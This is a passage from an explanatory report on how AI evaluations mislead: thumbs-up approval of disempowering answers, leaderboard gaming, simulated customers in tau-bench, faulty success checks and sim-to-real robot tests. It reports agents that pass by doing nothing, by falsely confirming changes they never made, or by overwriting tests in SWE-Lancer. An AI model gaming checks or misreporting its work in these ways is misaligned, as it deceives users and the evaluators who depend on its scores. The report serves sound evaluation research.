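The findings about approval come from a different sample of 563,612 interactions, which users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to these. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs up, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. The paper shows these differences in a chart but doesn't state their size.

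Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subject areas, which suggests it doesn't arise just because personal conversations get better ratings than technical ones, where a failure is often obvious. It's harder to tell whether the users were mistaken. The classification concerns potential, and someone who asks for a complete message to a landlord may get a good one and be rightly pleased. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer.

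Some conversations contained signs that the potential had become real, such as a user saying they regretted sending Claude's message. Approval was well below the baseline when users had apparently acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but above it when they had apparently adopted false beliefs.

This contrast resembles what Li and colleagues found when they showed simulated users the results of an agent's work. Someone whose message has started a quarrel can see the result, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy sees nothing wrong. However, the low ratings partly result from the method, because Sharma and colleagues often identified harmful actions and judgements by the user's regret, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. These cases also exclude users who regretted something later and never returned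 to the conversation.

The people who rate conversations may also have changed. Approval in the sample rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential also rose. Claude may have improved, or users may have had fewer basic failures to complain about, which would leave a larger share of personal conversations among those rated. Clicking a thumb also sends Anthropic the whole conversation. This may deter some people from rating conversations about private problems, and that reluctance could have weakened over time.

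Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would favour disempowering answers. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers, then used the model to select among them. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering answers. This model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a developer that uses human feedback doesn't necessarily reproduce the bias in raw thumbs ratings, but using the model didn't remove the problem either.

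### Public voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, collects approval in public. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, using a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their ratings:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes, ignoring ties.

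Hiding the chatbots' names prevents voters from favouring a brand, and asking them to compare answers avoids the problem that people use star ratings differently. But a vote records only which answer someone preferred at first reading, and voters often can't tell whether a factual answer is right.

Presentation also affects votes. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the site's operators added differences in length and formatting to the formula to estimate how each affected the vote. Length had by far the largest effect, with longer answers winning more often. Adjusting for style changed the order of the models, and GPT-4o mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, fell. The adjustment is useful, but it also discounts some real quality, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more of what the user needed.

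Developers can also influence the ranking by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, another example of the optimizer's curse. An error of that size makes a model look as though it would win 53% of votes against an equally good one. New votes after the release would gradually correct the rating if the site stopped relying on the old ones.

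New votes can't correct the ranking when a developer enters a version tailored to voters. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, optimised for conversation, which reached second place in the site's ranking. When the site tested the version the public could download, it ranked around thirty places lower. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer and announced stricter rules.

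But the operators rejected much of the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They said that any developer could test models before release, that they had published this policy in 2024, and that they listed scores only for publicly available models. They also said the paper's simulations exaggerated the benefit of testing many versions. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. A public-release rule prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 case if the operators enforce it. But a developer can still test many styles in private and release the one voters like best, and its high rating will then accurately measure voters' preferences.

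## Audits of simulated users and automatic success checks

LMArena's voters are real people, but they often can't check the answers they vote on. Agent benchmarks such as τ-bench check the outcome, but they use a language model to play the customer and a program to decide whether the task succeeded. Researchers have audited simulated customers by replacing them with people, and success checks by looking for runs that were scored incorrectly.

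### People in place of simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three different people did each task, always with the same agent, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the same customers and built an index from 0 to 100 of how closely each model resembled the people.

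The index is the average of six scores. Four concern behaviour. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured features such as the share of messages with a polite phrase, and compared the simulator's figure M with people's figure H:

similarity = 100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity on this feature is 48. The fifth score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's and people's ratings, as a percentage of the rating scale. The last column of the table shows how closely people resembled one another:

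| Score | What it compares | DeepSeek V3.1, the best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much customers disclose, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate by difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
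| Ratings | Answers to a questionnaire | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average | | 76.0 | 92.7 |

A simulator with a high index doesn't necessarily give the right success rate. The communication score, for example, includes the use of dashes, which probably doesn't affect whether an agent books the right flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 overall, but the agent's success rates with it were off by an average of 8.6 points, compared with 11.9 for DeepSeek and 8.1 between groups of people.

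People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. One task was to return an air purifier. The person typed a name and postcode, had trouble identifying the order and needed eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation.

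The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. It did worse with the four models that developers had trained to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

Simulated users also inflated ratings. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 in detail, whose ratings were about as accurate as most other models'. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. A developer relying on its ratings would therefore overestimate how much customers liked the agent, but not how often they thought it had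 completed the task.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues told a GPT-5 mini simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks it became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages that expressed doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

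### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance.

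They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in 18 of these tasks. They chose the 18 by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then taking three that never succeeded, three that succeeded once, and so on up to three that succeeded every time.

The simulator made hard tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy. On tasks the agent had never completed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks it had completed three times out of five in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with them. The average error across all six levels was 15.1 points.

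How Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks probably explains part of the result for the hardest ones. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks at 0% had failed every time by chance. They would have looked easier in a second round even with the same simulator. Task selection can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but that level contained only three tasks.

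The simulator was a worse substitute for some groups than for others:

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the group with the lower rate had only 22 members. Because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that the agent misunderstood the dialect. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulator's average error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians. The agent's success rates did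 not differ significantly between these countries.

### Do simulators flatter agents?

Zhou and colleagues report that most simulators make an agent look better than it is, while Seshadri and colleagues report errors in both directions. These findings are compatible because errors on hard and easy tasks can partly cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. The rate with American users was 45.2%, so their simulator also overestimated the agent's success overall, but only by about 5 points, which could be chance with 18 tasks.

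How much a simulator overstates an agent's success also depends on which users it replaces. The agent's success rate with speakers of Standard American English, 50.6%, is practically the same as its rate with simulated users, but its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English, 39.4%, is about 11 points below the simulated rate.

The human results aren't a perfect standard either. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone in 62.2% and 40.0% of them, respectively. A participant can misread an instruction about somebody else's luggage set, whereas a real customer knows what they want, though they may explain it badly. Zhou and colleagues used an LLM judge to discard conversations in which participants had played their role poorly. If they had kept these, the agent's success rate with people would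 probably have been lower, and the simulators would have appeared to overestimate it even more.

### Simulators that leak information or stop early

A simulated user can also fail at the role the benchmark gives it, whether or not it resembles a person. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven models play the customers in 375 tasks from the τ²-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The customers were told to wait until the agent asked for information, to invent nothing and to continue until they reached their goal. An LLM judge marked each conversation against a list of such requirements.

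The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on who played the customer. In 24.4% of its successful runs, the customer had broken at least one rule. One customer began a call to a phone company by giving a name and number that nobody had asked for. In another run, which still passed, the customer claimed to be switching off airplane mode but never used the tool for it.

The effect on success depended on which rule the simulated customer broke. When simulators abandoned their goal, for instance by stopping early, the agent's success rate was 52 points lower on average. They leaked information far more often, but the success rate was only 4 points lower when they did. Leaks mainly shortened the agent's work, with about one fewer tool call in successful runs.

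This result casts some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that agents do better with simulators partly because simulators supply all the details at the start. If that were so, leaks should have raised GPT-5.5's success rate, but on average they didn't. A weaker agent that forgets to ask for an order number might benefit more from leaks.

Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulator and used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write the requirements and apply them. They tested the model's judgments on the telecom tasks, where logs show what customers did to their phones. In 23 of the 54 runs where a customer failed to make a required change, the model found no fault with the customer at all.

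### One task and its possible verdicts

The success check can be wrong even if the simulated customer behaves perfectly. *τ-bench* (Yao et al.) gives the example of a customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent can't change the reservation, it should cancel it and book a new one. The airline's policy doesn't allow agents to change the customer's basic economy ticket, but it can be cancelled within 24 hours of booking, and the customer booked it 21 hours ago. The agent should therefore refuse the change, cancel the ticket and book a flight to San Francisco.

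Now suppose that the customer had booked two days ago instead. The policy would then forbid both the change and the cancellation, and the correct final database would be the original one. The table shows what τ-bench's check would decide in each case if the task didn't require the agent to mention any particular information:

| Time since booking | What the agent does | Check | Fair verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
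| 21 hours | Cancels and books the flight in the answer key | Pass | Pass |
| 21 hours | Cancels and books another flight that suits the customer equally well | Fail | Pass |
| 21 hours | Refuses the change and stops | Fail | Fail |
| Two days | Looks up the ticket and explains why it can't help | Pass | Pass |
| Two days | Sends empty replies | Pass | Fail |
| Two days | Changes nothing but claims that the customer is now flying to San Francisco | Pass | Fail |

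The valid alternative fails because the check accepts only one final state. A benchmark can avoid this by making the customer's request so specific that only one flight satisfies it, or by listing every acceptable result. The last row is the false confirmation described at the start of this report. A database check catches it when the agent should have changed something, but not when the agent should have refused.

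In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people who played the customers often disagreed with the automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs that passed. Some of the runs in that 33% were probably correct refusals, since 81% of the runs in which participants said policy had been an obstacle passed the check. Participants also rated the agent's efficiency, smoothness and other qualities nearly the same whether or not the run had passed.

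Zhou and colleagues treat these disagreements mainly as evidence that the check is too crude, but the participants could also have been wrong. Their screen showed some of the agent's tool use, but to spot a failure they had to notice the evidence there and understand it. Someone would have to check the disputed runs against the policy and the final database to find out who was right.

### The agent that does nothing

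The empty replies in the table come from a test by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns only empty replies passes all of them. This agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

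Zhu and colleagues say this overestimates performance by 38%, but 38% is the most an agent could gain from these tasks without any ability. A real agent that reads the policy and refuses deserves to pass. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the refusal tasks, since passing all of them would have given it a score of at least 38%. Reporting refusals separately and requiring evidence that the agent had looked up the ticket would be more informative.

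The same paper sets out the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers three areas:

- **The task:** whether an agent can pass only if it has the ability in question. Among other things, the checklist recommends isolating the agent from the answers, clearing away data from earlier runs and writing a program that solves each task to prove that it can be done.
- **The check:** whether a pass really means success. The list of correct final states should be complete, for example, and agents shouldn't be able to pass by guessing.
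- **The report:** whether the benchmark's developers disclose known flaws, give measures of uncertainty and compare agents with simple baselines.

Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their success checks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of these flaws raised scores and others lowered them. In KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics processors, the check varied the numbers in its test data but not their arrangement, which raised the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests. The section on detection methods covers this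 kind of deliberate exploitation.

### A scoring fault that changed the ranking

Some faults appear only when a check runs inside another team's software. τ-bench decides whether a run passed by resetting the database and carrying out the correct actions in it, and it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This is harmless in τ-bench's own program, which doesn't use the database again. But Chen's program, described in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), scored each run a second time after it had ended. The first check had left the correct solution in the database, so an agent that had only said goodbye could pass.

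Chen had recorded 4,320 runs on 30 shop tasks in this way. To correct them, Chen repeated every recorded tool call in a clean database and compared the result with the answer key. The tools returned exactly the same text as before in all 33,402 cases, so the reconstruction seems accurate. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%:

| Agent | With the fault | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
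| Qwen3.7 Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The fault undermined ranking validity because it added different amounts to the agents' scores, ranging from 24 to 34 points. The agent that had seemed best came third after correction. With the fault, the top two agents were only 0.3 points apart, too close to rank reliably. The corrected gap of 8.8 points between Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek is larger than chance would easily explain, but the gap between the two leading Qwen models is not.

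The wrong scores in this single-author preprint came from Chen's own program, so they don't cast doubt on published τ-bench results, but they do show that a plausible score proves little. Chen recommends testing a check on runs whose correct verdict is known, such as one that does nothing and one that follows the answer key. Chen combined three such tests with five that look for side effects, such as whether the check alters the database or changes its verdict depending on the order in which it scores the runs. When Chen planted seven kinds of fault in three versions of a check, the eight tests detected every kind but missed one variant of a fault in all three versions. Since Chen designed both the faults and the tests, the detection rate for unknown faults is probably lower.

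### Wrong answer keys

An automatic check can also fail because its answer key is wrong. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems. The leaderboard now offers the other 26 as a subset, described in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of the excluded tasks had wrong passenger details in the key or asked for actions on dates that had already passed. Others had keys that required something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that isn't eligible. Errors of this last kind harm comparisons most, because they fail agents that obey the policy and can pass agents that break it.

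Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, has since made many corrections suggested by users to the airline, shop and telecom tasks, so comparing scores from different versions is risky. Some disagreements seem to remain. Chen cites an audit of 300 runs on the shop tasks in τ³-bench, the 2026 version, in which the verdict conflicted with the agent's recorded actions in 24 cases.

Other benchmarks have had similar problems. A revision of Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the agents shown in the announcement scored higher afterwards, so some correct work had probably been marked as failed before. Developers can find many such errors before release, but it takes manual work. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service tasks with emotional customers, people reviewed all 580 tasks and found 101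 that needed correcting. As a further check, a person completed selected tasks that every model had failed.

### LLM judges on web tasks

Exact text matching often rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Benchmarks for web agents therefore sometimes use an LLM judge, which can match "two hours" with "120 minutes". WebArena, which tests agents on websites, combines a judge with text matching and checks of the final state.

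Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge could be too lenient. Some tasks are impossible, and their reference answer is "N/A". The judge accepted an empty reply to these as correct, so here too an agent could pass by doing nothing. WebArena's text matching checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the reply, so an agent could list several prices and pass if one of them was right. Together, these faults raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

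This error is small compared with the 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, but it may be larger elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using the judge without measuring its accuracy or consistency. They recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with people's in a pilot test, since the accuracy of such judges varies by subject. The telecom runs that Jain and Sandhu checked against the logs suggest that the pilot should include failures that are easy to overlook as well as typical runs.

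### Passing once and passing every time

Even a perfect check gives different pictures of an agent depending on how researchers combine repeated runs. Suppose an agent passes 60% of all runs. It might always pass six tasks out of ten and always fail the rest, or it might have a 60% chance on every task. Yao and colleagues' pass^k, the chance of passing all of k attempts at a task, separates the two cases:

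| Measure | Always passes 60% of tasks | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a single attempt | 60% | 60% |
| Passes at least one of eight attempts | 60% | 99.9% |
| Passes all eight attempts (pass^8) | 60% | 1.7% |

An airline's customers usually make one attempt each, so 60% of them will get what they want with either agent. But the airline could safely give the first agent the kinds of request it always handles and pass the rest to staff. It couldn't do this with the second agent, because it might fail on any request.

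A high pass^k doesn't make up for a bad check. The agent that does nothing passes the same 38% of airline tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%, which is higher than an agent that scores 35% on a single attempt can reach. If the answer key is wrong, a correct agent will fail all eight attempts, and more runs will only make the wrong result look more certain.

The simulated customer also affects pass^k, since it may phrase its request differently in each attempt. Simulators vary less in style than people do, so a pass^k measured with them may overstate how consistently an agent would serve real customers. None of these studies measured this effect directly.

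### The case for simulation and automatic checks

Despite these faults, developers will keep using simulation and automatic checks because they are much cheaper than people. Seshadri and colleagues expected their participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, one round of the original 165 τ-bench tasks would take people about 26 hours. The cheapest simulator that Jain and Sandhu found to meet a reasonably high standard costs less than two cents per conversation, or about $3 for 165. Running the agent costs more. On *TAU-bench Airline*, another page of the Princeton leaderboard, three agents cost about $18, $21 and $30 for the airline tasks. At these prices, a developer can test an agent on hundreds of tasks instead of a few dozen, and can repeat the test after every major change.

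Zhou and colleagues report some of the results most critical of simulators, but still defend using them for quick, broad comparisons. They recommend testing all the candidate agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with them and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. The human test matters because a simulator that overrates some agents more than others could reverse their order.

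Neither study with real people shows how often this happens, because each tested only one agent with its participants. It is reasonable to trust a simulated lead of 30 points more than a lead of five. Similarly, the LLM judge in GAUGE ordered agents well only when they were far apart. But little direct evidence shows how large a lead must be before it is likely to hold with real customers.

Automatic tests are also easier to repeat, although simulated customers give different answers each time and companies withdraw old models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Yao and colleagues had tested, but Anthropic had retired it. Records of what an agent did last longer. Chen couldn't regenerate the 4,320 faulty runs but could still correct their scores because the tool calls had been saved. Star ratings couldn't have been corrected this way, because they don't record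 what happened to the database.

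## Robots and simulated bodies: what a success rate leaves out

Even when an observer can see whether a robot has completed its task, a success rate measures only how often it did so, not what it did along the way. Researchers also test most robots in simulators, where the robots may succeed in ways that wouldn't work in a real kitchen.

### Reaching the right place

A navigation test puts an agent somewhere in a building, usually a simulated one, and counts a success if the agent stops close enough to a target. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that the agent also have to signal its arrival, because otherwise it could succeed just by wandering past the target.

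They also proposed a measure that rewards short routes, called success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. For episode i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't, lᵢ is the length of the shortest possible route, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's route. Here is an example with three episodes:

| Shortest route | Agent's route | Outcome | Score |
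|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10 m | Success | 1 |
| 8 m | 16 m | Success | 0.5 |
| 5 m | 6 m | Failure, stopped too far away | 0 |

The agent's success rate is 67% and its SPL is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. An agent that reached all three targets by routes twice as long as necessary would also have an SPL of 0.5. A hospital choosing an agent to deliver medicines would probably prefer the second one, so it needs both numbers.

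SPL counts only distance, so an agent can turn on the spot for a minute without lowering its score. A robot that scrapes along every wall or cuts in front of people can still score 1. SPL also ignores the route the user asked for. If someone tells a robot to go around the wet floor, it gets a higher SPL for driving straight across. In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem by joining existing routes into longer ones, so that heading straight for the end often meant disobeying the instruction. Their measure compares the agent's whole path with the path described.

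### Sliding along walls

Ignoring collisions once made simulated results a poor guide to real ones. In Habitat, a widely used navigation simulator, an agent that hit a wall at an angle used to slide along it, while a real robot would get stuck.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested nine navigation models in a real laboratory and in a virtual copy built from a scan of it. With the simulator settings of the 2019 Habitat competition, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of only 0.18. The agents had learned to slide through spaces that a real robot couldn't pass. The correlation rose to 0.844 after the researchers turned sliding off and adjusted other settings. They tuned the simulator using the same nine models, so the second figure is probably somewhat too high. The competition's organisers turned sliding off in 2020.

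### Agents that didn't need to look or listen

An agent can also succeed without using the information the test is meant to require. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2019) trained agents to follow directions through a building or answer questions about one, but withheld either the camera images or the text. Some of these agents beat the published baselines by up to 29 percentage points, since those baselines often acted at random or gave the most common answer.

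An agent can do well without seeing because buildings and questions are predictable. It may walk forward, since corridors tend to continue, or guess that a sofa is brown. A 50% success rate is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent uses what it sees if the same agent without vision succeeds in 10% of tasks than if it succeeds in 45%.

### Small changes to a familiar table

The same question arises for robot arms. Many now run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Roboticists call such a trained controller a policy.

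A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *PAIR* (2026) describes four groups of tasks, which vary the objects' positions, the objects themselves, the goal and the length of the task. In *PAIR*'s tests, a policy trains on a group and then attempts each task in that group 50 times from official starting states. A policy could do well by learning roughly where each object will be and repeating the movement that worked in training.

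Two variants of LIBERO from 2025 test for this. LIBERO-PRO, by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, changes the original tasks in four ways. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists these as an unseen task in a familiar scene, swapped object positions, a reworded instruction and restyled objects. Policies that scored above 90% on the original tasks scored as low as 0% on the changed ones. Some still carried out the grasp after an irrelevant object had replaced the target, and behaved the same way when the instruction was gibberish.

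LIBERO-Plus, by Fei, Wang and colleagues, varies the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the arrangement of objects. Modest changes to some of these, especially the camera angle and the starting position, lowered the robot policies' success rate from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but further tests suggested that the policies tended to ignore the instruction altogether, so this result doesn't show that they understand language. In a familiar scene, the objects on the table may be enough to identify the task.

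Faults in the new tests caused part of this collapse. According to *Faster and Better?* (2026), an audit of robot benchmarks, LIBERO-PRO took some instructions from outdated file names, so a robot could receive an instruction to turn a stove on when the task was to turn it off. It also loaded old object positions that didn't match the new scenes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that control robots, reports that the audit's corrections raised one policy's success rate on one part of LIBERO-PRO from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first. The corrected figure is still far below the 90% common on the original tasks.

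LIBERO-Plus had faults too, including some instructions that contained leftover text such as camera settings. If policies largely ignore instructions, this text probably didn't affect them much, but only tests with corrected instructions can show whether it did.

Tests on hardware partly support the findings from simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks with a real arm. Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new arrangements of objects. Reworded instructions and visual changes such as blur or coloured light had less effect. The visual changes did not include moving the camera, so these results don't confirm the large effect of camera movement in LIBERO-Plus.

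Other kinds of controller fail under different changes. Li and colleagues' survey describes coding agents, which write and repair a program for the robot instead of learning movements from demonstrations. One such system reached 98.8% success on ten LIBERO-PRO tasks with changed positions, after practising in the simulator. In another experiment, moving the camera lowered the written programs' success rate to 9%, while a policy trained on examples from such programs still succeeded 69% of the time. The programs can look up an object's position, but they may depend on the camera staying in place.

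A LIBERO score also depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed to do. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, the reasoning model trained only on LIBERO averaged 74.4% at a very high effort setting and 21.9% at a low one. It ran out of tokens, the units of data it processes, in a third of its attempts at the longest tasks. Unless the effort setting and the number of such cutoffs are reported with the success rate, readers can't tell whether the robot lacked skill or only needed more time to reason.

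### Comparing simulated and real scores

The most direct way to validate a simulator is to test the same policies in it and on a real robot. Researchers usually report two figures. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is policy i's real score, yᵢ is its simulated score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Because r doesn't depend on the scores' overall level, a simulator that halved every real score would still have an r of 1.

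Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator gets the order wrong. For each policy, it takes the policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and finds the largest real difference in score:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator and reality disagree about whether policy i scored lower than policy j, and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of 0 is best, and swapping two nearly equal policies raises it only slightly.

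Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built simulated copies of real scenes from videos. On three of their seven tasks, they compared the policies π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 after training them on real demonstrations. These are the results for two of those tasks, stacking dishes and throwing a cup into a bin with a lid:

| | Dishes, real | Dishes, simulated | Bin, real | Bin, simulated |
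|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 20% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 48% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the dishes, the average real score is 80%, and the three policies differ from it by 20, 20 and −40 points. Their simulated scores differ from the simulated average by about 1, 31 and −33 points. Multiplying each policy's two differences and adding the products gives 1,960, and dividing that by √(2,400 × 2,051) gives an r of 0.88. The MMRV is 0.

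π0 never failed on the real robot but failed two thirds of the time in simulation, though GR00T still scored below both other policies there. A developer could use the simulator to rule out GR00T, but not to predict how often π0 would fail on the real robot. The MMRV of 0 doesn't show that ranking π0.5 above π0 was correct, because both had perfect real scores and MMRV doesn't penalise separating a tie. The 34% figure also can't come from the 25 runs per task that Ranawaka and colleagues describe.

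For the bin task, r is 0.91, slightly higher than for the dishes, but π0.5 was the only policy that succeeded in simulation, presumably once in 25 runs. Without that success, all the simulated scores would have been zero and r would have been undefined. The MMRV is 0.067 because π0 and GR00T both scored zero in simulation but differed by 20 points in reality, and the formula averages over three policies but counts this difference for only one of them.

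Over all seven tasks, the average r was 0.911. Ranawaka and colleagues also tested the policies in PolaRiS, a rival system, where r ranged from −0.40 to 0.82 and averaged about 0.31 over the six tasks for which it could be calculated. This comparison may be unfair to PolaRiS, because they built its scenes themselves and left out the short extra training in simulation that PolaRiS's developers consider important for accuracy.

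### Few policies and a wide spread of ability

A correlation based on three policies is weak evidence that simulated scores track real ones. If the two sets of scores were unrelated and normally distributed, r would still exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time. A simulator that ranked the three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. With five policies, an r of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.99.

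The policies' range of ability also matters. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, compared six policies on seven tasks. On the real robot, three of them succeeded in 54% to 66% of runs and the other three in only 2% to 7%. Suppose a simulator could tell the strong group from the weak one but reversed the order within each:

| Policy | Real success | Hypothetical simulated success |
|---|---|---|
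| X-VLA | 66% | 54% |
| π0.5 | 64% | 64% |
| π0 | 54% | 66% |
| OpenVLA | 7% | 2% |
| NORA-Long | 4% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 2% | 7% |

The correlation would still be 0.97, but a developer who chose the policy with the best simulated score would get one that succeeds 54% of the time instead of 66%. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.08 gives a better idea of this loss, but only if readers know how close the strong policies' success rates are.

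Wang and colleagues' actual simulator did much better than this, with an average error of 2.1 points across policies and tasks. But they trained a separate version of each policy on simulated data for use in the simulator. Their result therefore shows that the same kinds of model do well in simulation and in the real world, but not that the simulator can predict how a particular trained policy will behave on a real robot.

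Eight AI models also compared pairs of videos of simulated runs and chose the better run in each pair. The models disagreed about whether X-VLA or π0.5 was best. The real trials don't show which is better either, because with 140 runs each, the 2-point difference between the two has a margin of error of about 11 points.

### Strong and weak agreement

One of the highest reported correlations comes from a test against RoboArena. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes real-robot comparisons at seven institutions, which all used the same type of robot arm. An evaluator picks a task, runs two policies without knowing which is which, says which did better, and scores how far each one got. The method resembles Chatbot Arena, except that the evaluator watches the robot do the task.

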